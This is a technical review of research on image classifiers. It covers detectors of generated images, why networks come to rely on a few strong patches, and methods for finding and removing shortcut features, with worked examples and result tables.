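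Detectors often fail on images from a family of generators they weren't trained on. *Methods and Trends in Detecting Generated Images* (Mahara and Rishe, 2025) reviews nine detectors based on pixel patterns and describes only three as working across families. The next table shows accuracy for detectors trained only on Stable Diffusion 1.4. UnivFD uses features from CLIP, C2P-CLIP fine-tunes CLIP with captions, and the last row shows the CLIP version of the new method. BigGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older kind of generator. Unlike the published averages, those in the table exclude the generator used for training.

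| Detector | Midjourney | ADM | VQDM | BigGAN | Average of seven unseen generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 54.9% | 53.5% | 56.6% | 52.0% | 68.1% |
| UnivFD | 93.9% | 71.9% | 81.6% | 90.5% | 87.7% |
| C2P-CLIP | 88.2% | 96.4% | 96.5% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Panoptic Patch Learning | 94.8% | 94.7% | 98.5% | 98.0% | 97.0% |

Two of the seven generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Wukong, are hardly new to these detectors, since even ResNet-50 scores 99.7% and 98.2% on them. The lead over C2P-CLIP is also too small to mean much. When the researchers re-created a fixed half of each photograph instead of a random one, average accuracy was 94.3% with the left half and 90.0% with the right. There is no obvious reason for the side to matter, so results may vary by several points between training runs.

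The improvement over UnivFD is large, but it might not come only from using more patches. The composites show the same scenes as real photographs, so the network can no longer use subject matter to tell the two apart. Dropping random patches, which does not change the subject matter, gave scores between 88.5% and 94.2%.

These methods still don't reliably detect generated images found online. On Chameleon, a set of realistic images collected from websites, the best version was 72.1% accurate after training on images from all the generators in the benchmark. It detected only half of the generated images, and labeling every image "real" would be about 57% accurate.

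### One loss per patch

Chai, Bau and colleagues (2020), in *What makes fake images detectable?*, had already forced detectors to use every patch. They shortened two convolutional networks, ResNet and Xception, to their first few layers, so that each output depended on a small patch, as in a BagNet. Each patch had its own loss during training, and the detector averaged the patches' probabilities at test time.

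The detectors were trained on faces from one GAN and tested on images from other generators. The table shows average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks generated images above real ones. A perfect ranking scores 100.

| Test generator | ResNet, first layer | Full ResNet-18 | Xception, two blocks | Full Xception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 97.2 | 64.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| StyleGAN2, different face dataset | 71.8 | 52.4 | 90.9 | 74.3 |
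| Gaussian mixture model | 80.7 | 54.7 | 91.4 | 41.0 |
| Glow | 72.8 | 47.1 | 67.5 | 55.9 |

The shortened networks do better in every row, but limiting a network to small regions isn't the only way to make it generalise. A full network trained on blurred and compressed images reached 97.3 on Glow.

The most revealing patches usually showed hair or background. Chai and colleagues then fine-tuned the generator to fool their detector, whose accuracy fell from 100% to below 65%. Accuracy recovered when they trained a new detector, which relied less on the background and more on facial features. So other patches still contained useful evidence after the generator had learned to hide some of it.

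Differences in file format can produce the same kind of result for the wrong reason. When the real and generated images were in different formats, the detectors had perfect average precision on several test sets, because a format also leaves traces in every patch. The researchers avoided this by processing and saving all images the same way.

Shortening a network changes its depth and its receptive field as well as its loss. *Look Closer* isolates the loss better by keeping the full network and feeding it crops of 64 by 64 pixels. If zⱼ is the score for crop j, y is the label and ℓ is the loss function, the two options are

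one loss per image: ℓ((1/n) Σⱼ zⱼ, y)
one loss per crop: (1/n) Σⱼ ℓ(zⱼ, y)

Suppose two crops of a generated image score 8 and −2, where a positive score means "generated". Their average is 3, so the usual logistic loss for the image is 0.05. If each crop has its own loss instead, the second crop's loss is 2.13, and training keeps raising its score.

These are the average accuracies on eight generators, including the training generator.

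| Network | Whole image | Crops, one loss per image | Crops, one loss per crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.1% | 72.4% | 95.4% |
| Xception | 79.4% | 80.2% | 95.2% |
| Swin-T | 77.8% | 77.7% | 93.6% |

Cutting the image into crops made almost no difference until each crop had its own loss. The size of the gain is uncertain because the researchers picked the 95.4% ResNet-50 result by its score on the test generators and can't fully reconstruct how they picked the others. In one case they could check, choosing a version of the network by its test score added 3.3 points, much less than the 15 to 23 points in the table. Selection therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

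A detector trained this way needs few crops at test time. On a second benchmark, Xception was 87.3% accurate with one crop, 92.5% with 16 and 93.0% with 64. But the traces are fragile. JPEG compression lowered Swin-T's accuracy from 93.4% to 80.7%, and on Chameleon the best version detected only 38% of generated images.

### Why the strongest patch dominates

A small linear model shows how this preference can arise. Suppose patch i of every image has one feature, with the value +sᵢ if the image is generated and −sᵢ if it is real. The examples are otherwise identical. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. Its margin, the score in favour of the correct label, is

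m = Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ

The loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and each step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights by

Δwᵢ = η g sᵢ, with g = 1/(1 + e^m)

The factor g is the same for every patch. If all weights start at zero, then wᵢ = G sᵢ at any point in training, where G is the sum of ηg over the steps so far. Patch i therefore contributes

wᵢsᵢ = G sᵢ²

Strength enters twice, because a strong feature makes its weight grow faster and is then multiplied by that larger weight.

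If one patch has strength 3 and nine have strength 1, the strong patch contributes 9G and each weak patch contributes G. The strong patch therefore supplies half of the 18G total, and each weak patch supplies about 6%.

Once the loss is small, the weak patches gain little more. At a margin of 6, the classifier is 99.8% confident, the strong patch contributes 3, and each of the nine weak patches contributes 1/3. By then g has fallen from 0.5 to 0.0025, and doubling every contribution would take about 400 times as many steps as training had taken so far. Without the strong patch, each weak patch would have contributed 2/3 by the time the margin reached 6, twice as much as it does with the strong patch present.

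The strong patch in this example isn't strong enough to explain the masking results. Removing it lowers the margin from 6 to 3, which still leaves the classifier 95% confident. With a strength of 10, it would supply 92% of the score, and removing it would leave a margin of about 0.5, which a little noise could reverse.

Real networks also use the same weights for every patch. The squared rule still holds if each patch contains a different kind of trace, so that the patches' feature vectors are at right angles. If all patches contain the same trace, learning it from the strong patch also helps with the weak ones, and contributions grow with s instead of s². The strong patch would then supply 3/12, or a quarter. Few-patch bias should therefore be worst when the generator leaves different kinds of trace in different patches. This may well happen, since Yang and colleagues show examples with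 broken lines in one place and unnatural noise or blurred boundaries in another.

The model also suggests why both remedies work. In the composites, the strongest trace is often missing, so the loss on those images stays high and the other weights keep growing. With one loss per patch, every patch has its own g. By the time each weak patch in the example reaches a margin of 2, the strong patch has a margin of 4.3 and supplies only 19% of the total margin.

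### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a related effect, in which features that occur often in a class slow down the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) extends the idea to strong and weak features. If zⱼ* is the network's response to feature j at the end of training and sᵢ is the strength of feature i, then feature i starves feature j when

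dzⱼ*/d(sᵢ²) < 0

According to the paper's main theorem, if two features influence some of the same examples, strengthening the stronger one reduces the network's final response to the weaker one.

The proof assumes two classes, a small overlap between the features, cross-entropy loss with a penalty on large weights, and a network so wide that its output is almost linear in its weights. A feature here is a direction calculated from the network's gradients over the whole training set. It can span many patches, so the theorem supports the general mechanism more than any claim about particular patches.

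The paper's remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large scores instead of large weights. It would not change the relative weights in the ten-patch example, because any loss that depends only on the score gives weights proportional to sᵢ. It can help only when examples differ in which features they contain.

Experiments with ordinary deep networks suggest that it helps in such cases. ResNet-50 was trained to tell blond from dark hair in a dataset where blond men make up only 0.85% of the images. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. Four settings were tuned for this result.

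In another test, the colour of handwritten digits predicted the label during training but usually pointed to the wrong label at test time. The method raised accuracy from 24% to 68%, close to the maximum of 75%, which was limited because some labels were deliberately wrong. The network still learned to use colour but predicted less confidently from it, so the digit's shape could outweigh it. The researchers tuned the method on the test data, so these results show its performance under favourable conditions.

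### One feature out of two

In the linear model, two equally strong features contribute equally, but a non-linear network may learn only one of them. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) prove this for artificial images made of patches in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*. They call such data "multi-view" because several features can each identify the class. For example, a car is recognisable by its wheels or its headlights.

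In the simplest example, each class has two features. Both appear in 80% of images, only the first in 10%, and only the second in 10%. The network quickly learns one feature per class, which is enough to classify 90% of the training images. Once the network classifies these images correctly, they hardly affect the gradient. The remaining 10% are too few to teach the network the second feature, so it memorises the noise in those images instead. Training accuracy reaches 100%, but test accuracy stays at 90%.

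Which of the two features a network learns depends on its random starting weights, so averaging the outputs of several networks with different starting weights recovers both. In the general theorem, if a share μ of images has only one full-strength feature, a single network's error is about μ/2. The averaged networks have an error of at most 0.01μ, and so does a single new network trained to match their output.

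The theorem covers two-layer convolutional networks with a smoothed activation function, a very large number of classes, and features at right angles to each other. Deeper networks show the same pattern in practice. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, single ResNet-34 networks averaged 71.7% accuracy. Averaging the outputs of ten networks raised accuracy to 76.9%, and one network trained on their combined output reached 73.7%. Training all ten as a single large network gave only 68.9%, so the benefit doesn't come from size.

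Heatmaps for the ten networks also highlight different parts of the same cars. The theory predicts that detectors trained from different starting weights will sometimes settle on different patches. Comparing the effect of each patch across these detectors would test this.

### Signal and noise

*Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies when a network learns the useful patch of an image and when it memorises the useless one. Each artificial image has two patches. One is yμ, where y is the image's label, +1 or −1, and μ is a fixed signal vector. The other is random noise ξ, unrelated to the label and at right angles to μ. The network has two layers and applies its filters to both patches with the activation max(0, z)^q, where q is greater than 2.

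A filter's response to the signal grows at a rate proportional to

‖μ‖² × (current response)^(q−1)

Growth again depends on the squared strength, but it now also depends on the response itself, so a small initial difference between responses becomes a large one. With q = 3, a response that starts twice as high takes half as long to become large. The same effect can explain why random starting weights determine which of two equal features the network learns.

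Whether the network first learns the signal or memorises the noise depends on which is faster. Learning the signal takes time proportional to ‖μ‖^(−q). Memorising one noise patch takes time proportional to n‖ξ‖^(−q), because that patch appears in only one of the n training images. The network learns the signal first if n × SNR^q is large enough, where SNR is the ratio of the signal's length to the typical length of the noise. With q = 3 and a ratio of 0.1, this requires about 1,000 images, ignoring constants and logarithms.

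Cao and colleagues prove that training loss becomes tiny on both sides of this threshold, but test loss becomes tiny only on the side where the signal dominates. On the other side, test loss stays above a positive constant.

The proof requires extremely large patches. For q = 3, the number of values per patch must grow at least as fast as m⁴n⁴, where m is the number of filters and n is the number of training images. With 1,000 images, n⁴ alone is a trillion, while a 16 by 16 colour patch has 768 values. The theorem still shows how a network can fit its training data perfectly using the wrong patch, but it can't be used to predict how many images a real detector needs.

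Later papers relax some of the assumptions. *Benign Overfitting for Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) uses the ordinary ReLU activation, allows some wrong labels, and no longer requires signal and noise to be at right angles.

Label-independent noise is a poor model of a shortcut, because a network that memorises it fails even on ordinary test images, where a shortcut such as grass behind a cow still works. *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2025) comes closer by letting the noise distribution differ between classes, as backgrounds do in many datasets, so the "noise" patch can contain some information about the label. Modelling what happens when conditions change would also require test data in which the patch no longer contains that information.

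Training can also favour a solution that connects patches. *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure* (Jelassi, Sander and Li, 2022) proves this for a simplified vision transformer and a two-class dataset with built-in spatial structure. Several solutions would generalise equally well, but gradient descent finds one that captures which patches belong together. This "patch association" lets the network learn from fewer examples on a new dataset with the same spatial structure but different features. The theorem doesn't address images in which each patch carries enough evidence by itself, as when detecting generated images.

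## Can explanations find unknown shortcuts, and does removing them help?

A network that depends on a few strong clues can fail badly if one of them is a shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that many correction methods need someone to identify the shortcut first, so their usefulness depends on whether explanations can reveal unsuspected shortcuts.

### Clustering the heatmaps

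Lapuschkin and colleagues first noticed the source tag in the horse pictures by looking at individual heatmaps, which is too slow for a large dataset. They partly automated the search with a procedure called spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Group similar heatmaps by spectral clustering.
4. Use the eigenvalues from the clustering to find well-separated groups, and show these to a person.

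Spectral clustering treats the heatmaps as points in a graph, with a matrix W that holds the similarity of each pair. In its simplest form, it computes the eigenvalues of L = D − W, where D is a diagonal matrix of each heatmap's total similarity to the others. If the heatmaps fall into k groups with no similarity between groups, k eigenvalues are zero. Suppose heatmaps 1 and 2 have a similarity of 1, as do heatmaps 3 and 4, and the only other nonzero similarity is 0.1, between heatmaps 2 and 3. The eigenvalues are then 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105, and the jump after the second indicates two groups.

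SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" heatmaps. Heatmaps in one group highlighted the horse and rider, and those in another highlighted the hurdles. The other two groups highlighted the source tag, one in portrait pictures and one in landscape pictures. The tag probably forms two groups because SpRAy compares where the relevance falls, not what the picture shows there.

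The researchers already knew about the tag, so aeroplane pictures are a better test of whether SpRAy can find something new. The deep network needed square inputs, so the researchers padded the borders of pictures that weren't square. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and one group of heatmaps concentrated on it. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed that the network used it.

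### When nobody knows what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, however, found that most detection methods don't give users enough information to identify a shortcut (cited in Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues, 2025, *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers*).

In *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues planted shortcuts in training data, such as the letters "MGH" on X-rays to imitate a hospital tag. They tested heatmaps, measures of how strongly a network responds to a chosen concept, and rankings of the most influential training images. These explanations were ineffective when the user didn't already know the shortcut, especially if it was hard to see, like a blurred background. Heatmaps also sometimes suggested a shortcut in networks that didn't use one.

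SpRAy has the advantage of comparing many heatmaps. About a fifth of the horse pictures have a source tag, so someone who looks at ten random ones has an 89% chance of seeing at least one tag. If only 1% had a tag, the chance would be 10%, and they would have to look at 230 pictures for a 90% chance. Even if they saw a tag, they could mistake one highlighted corner for noise, while a group of similar heatmaps stands out.

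The tag and the blue padding also occupy a small, distinct part of the picture. Clustering wouldn't reveal a clue such as the stain on a tumour slide, which isn't confined to one part of the image. Someone who already suspects the stain can change its colour and see whether the prediction changes, but a heatmap gives little reason to suspect it.

### A clue that is missing from the test image

A heatmap of a test image can't mark a clue that is missing from the image, even if its absence caused the network's mistake. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, show this with a network trained to tell sheep from cows. They put a red square in the bottom right corner of the training pictures of sheep, but not in the test pictures. The network learned to rely on the square and often labelled test sheep as cows. Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the sheep in these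 pictures, which gave no hint of the problem.

Their solution is to draw the heatmap on a training image instead. They first score how much a training image influences a test prediction:

S = cos(∇L_test, ∇L_train)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss on an image with respect to the network's weights. S is high if a training step on the training image would also reduce the loss on the test image. The gradient of S with respect to the training image's pixels shows which pixels this influence depends on. For a misclassified image of a sheep, this gradient highlighted the red square in the most influential training image.

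Bacha and George also checked the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They kept only the highest-scoring pixels of a training image, trained on it for one step, and measured the change in loss on a test image. Keeping the top 20% of pixels lowered the loss by 0.078, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. When they kept 70%, the advantage over random pixels was no longer statistically clear. The 1,000 image pairs came from only 50 test images, so the published confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

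This method needs a mistake to start from, but no one has to suspect a particular shortcut beforehand. That makes it a promising complement to SpRAy, though the researchers planted the red square themselves and knew what they hoped to see. It would be less useful for a clue that people can't recognise even when a heatmap marks it.

### Comparing three networks

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, try to detect such clues with a method called OSCAR. It requires a suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex, but nobody needs to know what the attribute looks like in the image. The method compares three networks:

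- the network under test, T
- a network B, trained on the same task with data balanced by sex
- a network S, trained to predict sex

OSCAR divides each network's heatmaps into regions, ranks the regions by average attribution, and takes each region's median rank over all the test images. It then measures how closely T's ranking matches S's, beyond what B's ranking would explain. If r is the ordinary correlation between two rankings, this partial correlation is

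(r_TS − r_TB r_SB) / √[(1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_SB²)]

Suppose r_TB is 0.6 and r_SB is 0.5. If r_TS is 0.3, the partial correlation is zero, because the two networks' shared similarity to B accounts for all their agreement. If r_TS is 0.8, the partial correlation is 0.72.

The researchers trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, and fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. In each training set of 10,000 images, all but 50 followed the same pattern. For example, 4,975 of the 5,000 blond people were women. For ResNet-50, the partial correlation was 0.96 on faces and 0.91 on X-rays. It was 0.89 for a network that detected Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

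As the researchers added more exceptions to the training data, the partial correlation fell, which suggests that it depends on the strength of the shortcut. The correlation became negative for faces but only approached zero for X-rays. Achara and colleagues attribute this difference to whether the clue is localised, such as the lower part of the face, or spread over the image, such as the shadow of breast tissue. Their explanation is plausible, but the sign of a correlation is indirect evidence for it.

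OSCAR's statistical tests may overstate significance because they shuffle the regions as if they were independent. Grad-CAM's maps for ResNet-50 have only 49 cells, fewer than the number of regions, so neighbouring regions often share much of the same information. OSCAR also requires images that line up, as cropped faces do.

Finding an attribute in a network's features doesn't show that the network relies on it. In the same study, a simple classifier could identify sex from ResNet-50's features almost equally well after biased and balanced training on faces, with AUCs of 0.98 and 0.97 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Yet the two networks differed greatly in accuracy on the rarer combinations of hair and sex.

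### Finding and describing suspicious patches

Kuhn and colleagues don't require a suspected attribute. They start with a ViT-B/16 that has already learned the task, average each image's final patch tokens, and divide the images into two clusters. From the 20 most typical images in each cluster, they select the patches that differ most from those in the other cluster. To measure this difference, they use the keys from the last attention layer:

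P(p) = average over q of ‖K(p) − K(q)‖

K(p) is the key of patch p, averaged over the attention heads, and q ranges over the patches of the other cluster. A vision-language model describes the selected patches, and a language model summarises the descriptions. A person can then decide which cluster reflects a shortcut, or an automatic rule can select a cluster dominated by one class, where the network is confidently right about that class and confidently wrong about the other.

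The test used three datasets with known shortcuts. In photographs of skin lesions, 1,000 of 2,000 benign examples had coloured bandages, compared with 10 of 2,000 malignant ones. In knee X-rays, a letter marked 50% of healthy knees but 2.5% of arthritic ones. The third dataset contained pictures of cartons and storage chests from ImageNet, where Chinese watermarks are associated with cartons. The descriptions included blue and yellow circles, letters and numbers, and Chinese writing.

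In a user study, 50 people read such descriptions and picked the one that most likely described a shortcut. They were right 91.2% of the time, compared with 51.3% by chance. This is much easier than finding an unknown shortcut, because the researchers had checked that the correct answer was among the options and showed only descriptions from the cluster that the automatic rule had already selected.

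Dividing images into two clusters also suits datasets with one dominant shortcut. On the skin photographs, which come closest to a natural collection of images, the clusters matched the presence of a bandage in 76% of cases. The patches were more reliable, since all 200 that the researchers inspected contained a bandage.

### What the network used

Even an accurate heatmap of a freight car doesn't show whether the network used the car's shape or the graffiti on it. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a way to tell these apart, by breaking the network's tokens down into features that people can name. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each token x as a combination of a few features from a large learned set:

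z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), x̂ = W_dec z + b

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the vector b so that x̂ is close to x. The researchers then named about 6,600 features by examining the images and patches that activated each one most. Early layers mainly had features for colours and lines, while later layers had features for objects and their parts.

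To find out which features led to a label, they estimate how much feature u affects the label's score m through a feature d in the next layer:

I = (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u − u′)

where u′ is the feature's median value over the dataset. Suppose the graffiti feature has a value of 5 in one picture and a median of 1. If each unit of it raises the "freight car" feature by 0.5, and each unit of that raises the score by 2, then I = 2 × 0.5 × 4 = 4. In a real example, the features that fed most strongly into "freight car" responded to graffiti, containers and wheels.

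The researchers then removed one such feature in each of seven ImageNet classes. They measured how well the network separated pictures containing only the shortcut, such as graffiti without a train, from pictures of the real object. The average AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. A method that analyses every training picture in a class reached an AUC of 0.917, so finding the feature from a single picture worked almost as well.

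However, earlier research had already reported shortcuts in all seven classes, and the researchers chose pictures that contained them, so it isn't clear how often someone without that knowledge would pick the right feature or remove a useful one by mistake. The method also averages features over the patches of an image, so a heatmap is still useful for locating the graffiti.

### Worst-group accuracy

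A model can have high overall accuracy by relying on a shortcut that works on most test images, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the combination of label and clue where it does worst. Here is an invented example with 1,000 pictures of birds.

| Group | Pictures | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 480 | 475 | 99% |
| Landbird on land | 480 | 475 | 99% |
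| Waterbird on land | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Landbird on water | 20 | 12 | 60% |

Overall accuracy is 97%, but worst-group accuracy is 40%. Forming the groups requires knowing the clue, and small groups make worst-group accuracy noisy. In this example, one more correct answer would raise it by five points.

### Does removing the shortcut help?

Kuhn and colleagues remove a shortcut by dropping the tokens of suspicious patches, which avoids the problems of masking. A classifier selects the patches to drop from a new image by comparing each one with the patches found earlier. They then retrain the network's last layer on the remaining tokens. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

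| Method | Skin lesions | Knee X-rays | Cartons and chests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 51.7% | 37.3% | 69.0% |
| Equal group sizes (SUBG) | 52.7% | 47.7% | 80.3% |
| Retraining the last layer on balanced groups (DFR) | 59.3% | 41.7% | 80.3% |
| Extra weight on difficult images (JTT) | 66.3% | 40.0% | 72.0% |
| Dropping tokens | 61.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| Dropping tokens and retraining the last layer | 74.7% | 81.7% | 87.0% |

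Removing the marker clearly helped on knee X-rays, and average accuracy across the groups also rose, from 76.5% to 81.0%. The advantage over other methods is less certain on the other two datasets, because each result comes from three training runs that often differed by several points. The knee markers were also unusually easy to remove, because the researchers had pasted the same few letters into the corners of the training and test images, and their method found the marker every time.

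Clues that cover more of the image are harder to remove. Achara and colleagues used OSCAR's results to reduce the weight of regions associated with sex and increase that of regions associated with the task, just before the network averages its features over all positions. As a control, they used maps with the regions moved to the wrong places. The worst-group accuracies are below.

| Network and images | Before | After | Misplaced map |
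|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, faces | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| InceptionV3, faces | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| ResNet-50, X-rays | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| InceptionV3, X-rays | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

Reweighting improved ResNet-50 a lot on faces but did little for X-rays. A diffuse clue would explain this, though the researchers also note that the fluid appears in different places, so a fixed map can't emphasise the right region in every patient. The researchers chose the strength of the weights using part of the balanced test set, so using the method this way requires some labelled images of the rare groups.

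Removing a clue can also reduce accuracy where the clue helped. When Wang and Lu removed backgrounds from the input images in Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose, but accuracy on birds with their usual background fell from 98.1% to 93.0%. In UrbanCars, the equivalent figure fell from 98.3% to 90.7%. Their Evidence Reset, which edits the features partway through the network, reduced this accuracy by less than two points on both datasets.

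### Correcting the features with ClArC

*Finding and removing Clever Hans* (2022), by Anders, Weber and colleagues, introduced an earlier way to edit features, Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). ClArC first finds a direction v in the network's features that separates images with the shortcut from images without it.

One version adds the shortcut to images of other classes, either in the pictures or along v in the features, and then fine-tunes the network. The clue no longer predicts the label, so the network has less reason to use it. The other version needs no retraining. It changes an image's features h to

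h′ = h − v(v · (h − h₀))

where v has length 1 and h₀ is the average for images without the shortcut. If h = (5, 3), h₀ = (1, 2) and v = (1, 0), the result is (1, 3). The first feature returns to its usual value and the second stays the same.

This works well only if v contains little useful information. Kuhn and colleagues cite evidence that most neurons respond to a mixture of shortcuts and relevant features, so some loss of useful information is likely. Similarly, ComBat's correction for the hospital can distort signs of disease on tumour slides. Fine-tuning on images with the shortcut added seems safer, since the network can adjust its other weights, but it requires a realistic way to add the shortcut.

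### When one shortcut replaces another

A network that loses one shortcut may rely more on another, which Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) call a "Whac-A-Mole dilemma". Kuhn and colleagues found that removing one shortcut on CelebA led the network to use another. The face images also contained clues such as shirt collars, neckties and jewellery.

The linear model of few-patch bias shows how this can happen. In that model, each clue contributes to the margin in proportion to its squared strength. Suppose the object has strength 1, the background has strength 3, a second object in the scene has strength 2, and training continues until the margin is 7.

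| Clue | Contribution with the background | Contribution without it |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 4.5 | – |
| Second object | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| Object itself | 0.5 | 1.4 |

When the background of a test picture points to the correct label but the second object points to the wrong one, the original network classifies the picture correctly, with a margin of 4.5 − 2 + 0.5 = 3, but the corrected network gets it wrong, with a margin of 1.4 − 5.6 = −4.2. The corrected network does better when only the background is misleading, with a margin of 7 compared with the original's −2. So whether the correction helps depends on which clue is more likely to fail in use.

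UrbanCars tests for this problem because it has two shortcuts. In Wang and Lu's experiments on UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy was 65.0% for JTT and 66.2% for DFR, both slightly below GroupDRO. A method with several final classifiers, designed for datasets with more than one shortcut, did best of the four at 72.1%, but its worst group was still more than 20 points below average accuracy.

Some detectors of generated images spread their reliance over more patches, which may reduce a network's dependence on any single clue. This helps less if several of those clues are shortcuts that fail together.

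### Are transformers less prone to shortcuts?

Kuhn and colleagues chose new datasets partly because transformers already did well on the usual ones. They cite results from Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), whose ViT-B/16 had a worst-group accuracy of 89.3% on Waterbirds and 94.1% on CelebA after ordinary fine-tuning. In the *Gradient Starvation* experiments, a ResNet-50 reached only 40% on CelebA before correction.

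That gap can't be attributed to architecture alone, because the experiments also differed in their training. Ghosal, Ming and Li conclude that transformers are more robust than convolutional networks when pretrained on a sufficiently large dataset. Kuhn and colleagues got above 90% on CelebA with a ViT-B/16 pretrained on the standard ImageNet collection, so a transformer doesn't seem to need a larger collection to do well there. Their result doesn't show how a convolutional network with the same pretraining and fine-tuning would compare.

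The way a transformer is trained also matters. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, compared three versions of ViT-B/16. One learned from labels, while the other two used methods that learn without labels, DINO and MAE. The researchers removed one token at a time and recorded how far the probability of the correct label fell. They then calculated

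M-TSI = largest fall from a token outside the object's box / largest fall from a token inside it

On about 26,000 ImageNet photographs that all three versions classified correctly, average reliance on the surroundings was 0.64 for the version trained with labels, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE. All three have the same architecture, so the training method must account for the difference. Training without labels isn't enough to reduce this reliance, since MAE also uses no labels and had the highest value.

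A high M-TSI doesn't necessarily mean a network uses a shortcut. The class "space bar" had one of the highest averages, 4.99 for the version trained with labels. A network would reasonably use the rest of the keyboard to recognise a space bar, but the box covers only the bar. Kang and colleagues also found high values where the network relied on watermarks, which are better candidates for shortcuts.

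Transformers can still fail badly when exceptions are rare. ViT-B/16 had a worst-group accuracy of only 37.3% on the knee X-rays, where 25 of the 1,000 arthritic knees in the training set had a marker. Achara and colleagues' ResNet-50 scored lower on faces, at 20.8%, but its training set also had proportionally fewer exceptions. A fair comparison of architectures would require pretraining both networks on the same images with the same method, fine-tuning them on the same biased data, and varying the number of exceptions.
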